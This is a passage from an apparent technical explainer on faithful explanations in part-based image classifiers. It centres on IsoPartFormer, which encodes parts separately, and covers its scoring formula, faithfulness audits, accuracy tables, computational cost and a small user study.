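| IsoPartFormer, separate parts | 0.0 | 5.9 | 33.2 |

For every existing part-based or prototype network except PDiscoFormer, the average retained evidence is close to the 75% to 95% in the earlier single examples.

A low cross value can mislead. ProtoViT's cross value is only 9.8%, but painting over its other regions leaves more than four fifths of the photograph untouched. SOP's groups of patches overlap almost completely, so painting over the other groups removes few of the remaining group's pixels.

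High retained values don't always come from the surroundings either. Some networks may give even a plain grey patch a fairly high similarity to a prototype, which would count as retained evidence. With blur instead of the mean colour, PDiscoFormer retained 108%, so the measure is not strictly a share. Comparing the two versions of IsoPartFormer avoids this problem, because they have the same parts and compute their evidence in the same way. They differ in attention between parts, and one retained 86.0% while the other retained 5.9%.

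### IsoPartFormer

Aniraj and colleagues had already encoded parts separately to predict attributes. IsoPartFormer uses the same idea to classify the object:

1. Find the object in the photograph, crop the photograph to it, and divide the object into up to six parts.
2. Run each part's tokens through the transformer alone and average them into one vector per part.
3. For each of the up to 15 pairs of parts, run the two parts' tokens together through the last four layers to get a vector for the pair.
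4. Compare each vector with a learned prototype of every class for that part or pair, and add up the results.

For class c, part k contributes

z = s × w_k × (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1)

where f_k is the part's vector, P_ck is its prototype, w_k is the part's share of the object's area and s is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes 0 and anything less contributes a negative number. With a scale of 20, for example, a wing that makes up 30% of the bird and has a cosine similarity of 0.9 contributes −0.6. Pairs have a similar formula. The class score is the exact sum of all these terms, and no term can depend on pixels outside its own part or pair once the division into parts is fixed.

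ProtoPNet's points also add up exactly to its class score, so an exact sum alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore tested whether a part's stated contribution predicts what happens when that part is removed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer, and 0.11 to 0.17 for ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT.

IsoPartFormer's value is high largely because of its design, since removing a part's tokens deletes the terms that contain that part and leaves the other comparisons unchanged. The other networks' low values are more informative because the test does not force them to be low. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over the pixels instead of removing the tokens, IsoPartFormer still reached 0.90, compared with 0.31 for the version with full attention.

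They also replaced one part of a bird with the same part of another species. The new part still favoured the original species in 86% of cases with full attention, because the transformer encoded it together with the rest of the original bird, but in only 3% with separate parts. A user who saw the full-attention explanation would take the wing of one species as evidence for another.

Separating the parts costs little accuracy, as these figures for IsoPartFormer show:

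| Backbone | Attention | Birds (%) | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Full | 92.2 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| ViT-B | Separate parts | 90.7 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
| ViT-g | Full | 92.6 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| ViT-g | Separate parts | 91.9 | 91.5 | 93.3 |

IsoPartFormer with ViT-g and separate parts averaged 94.3% over eleven datasets. The best of the other networks, Zhu and colleagues' network with full attention, averaged 93.7%. So the other networks' losses in the audit don't mean that separate parts contain too little information to classify a bird.

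### What the guarantee depends on

The main version of IsoPartFormer needs a backbone with more than a billion parameters. The version with the smaller ViT-B backbone, which has 87 million, scores only about a point lower on birds, but it still relies on large models. Both versions use ViT-g to find the parts and another large transformer to find the object. With these steps included, the ViT-B version needs about 33 times as much computation as an ordinary ViT-B classifier.

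Cropping the photograph to the object raised IsoPartFormer's accuracy on birds by only 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 to 5.4 points for the other networks. The parts have to be fairly large, though. Accuracy fell from 92.3% with two parts to 90.9% with twelve.

As with ProtoMask's crops, the guarantee holds only for a fixed division into parts, and the steps that find the object and its parts use the whole photograph. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part and then repeated these steps, the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. When they replaced the background with one from another photograph, the prediction changed in 21.5% of cases, compared with 18.5% for the version with full attention. The prediction never changed when they kept the original crop and parts. The background can therefore still affect the decision by changing where the parts lie.

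The outlines of the parts could also reveal the species, as masked regions sometimes do. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by filling every part with the mean colour while keeping its outline. Accuracy on birds fell to 0.7%, barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

A study with 33 participants adapted HIVE's two tasks and found no clear benefit for users from IsoPartFormer. In the distinction task, participants picked the right species in 43.4% of trials with IsoPartFormer and 40.4% with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be chance. In the agreement task, they scored 53.4% with IsoPartFormer and 64.6% with Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 50%.
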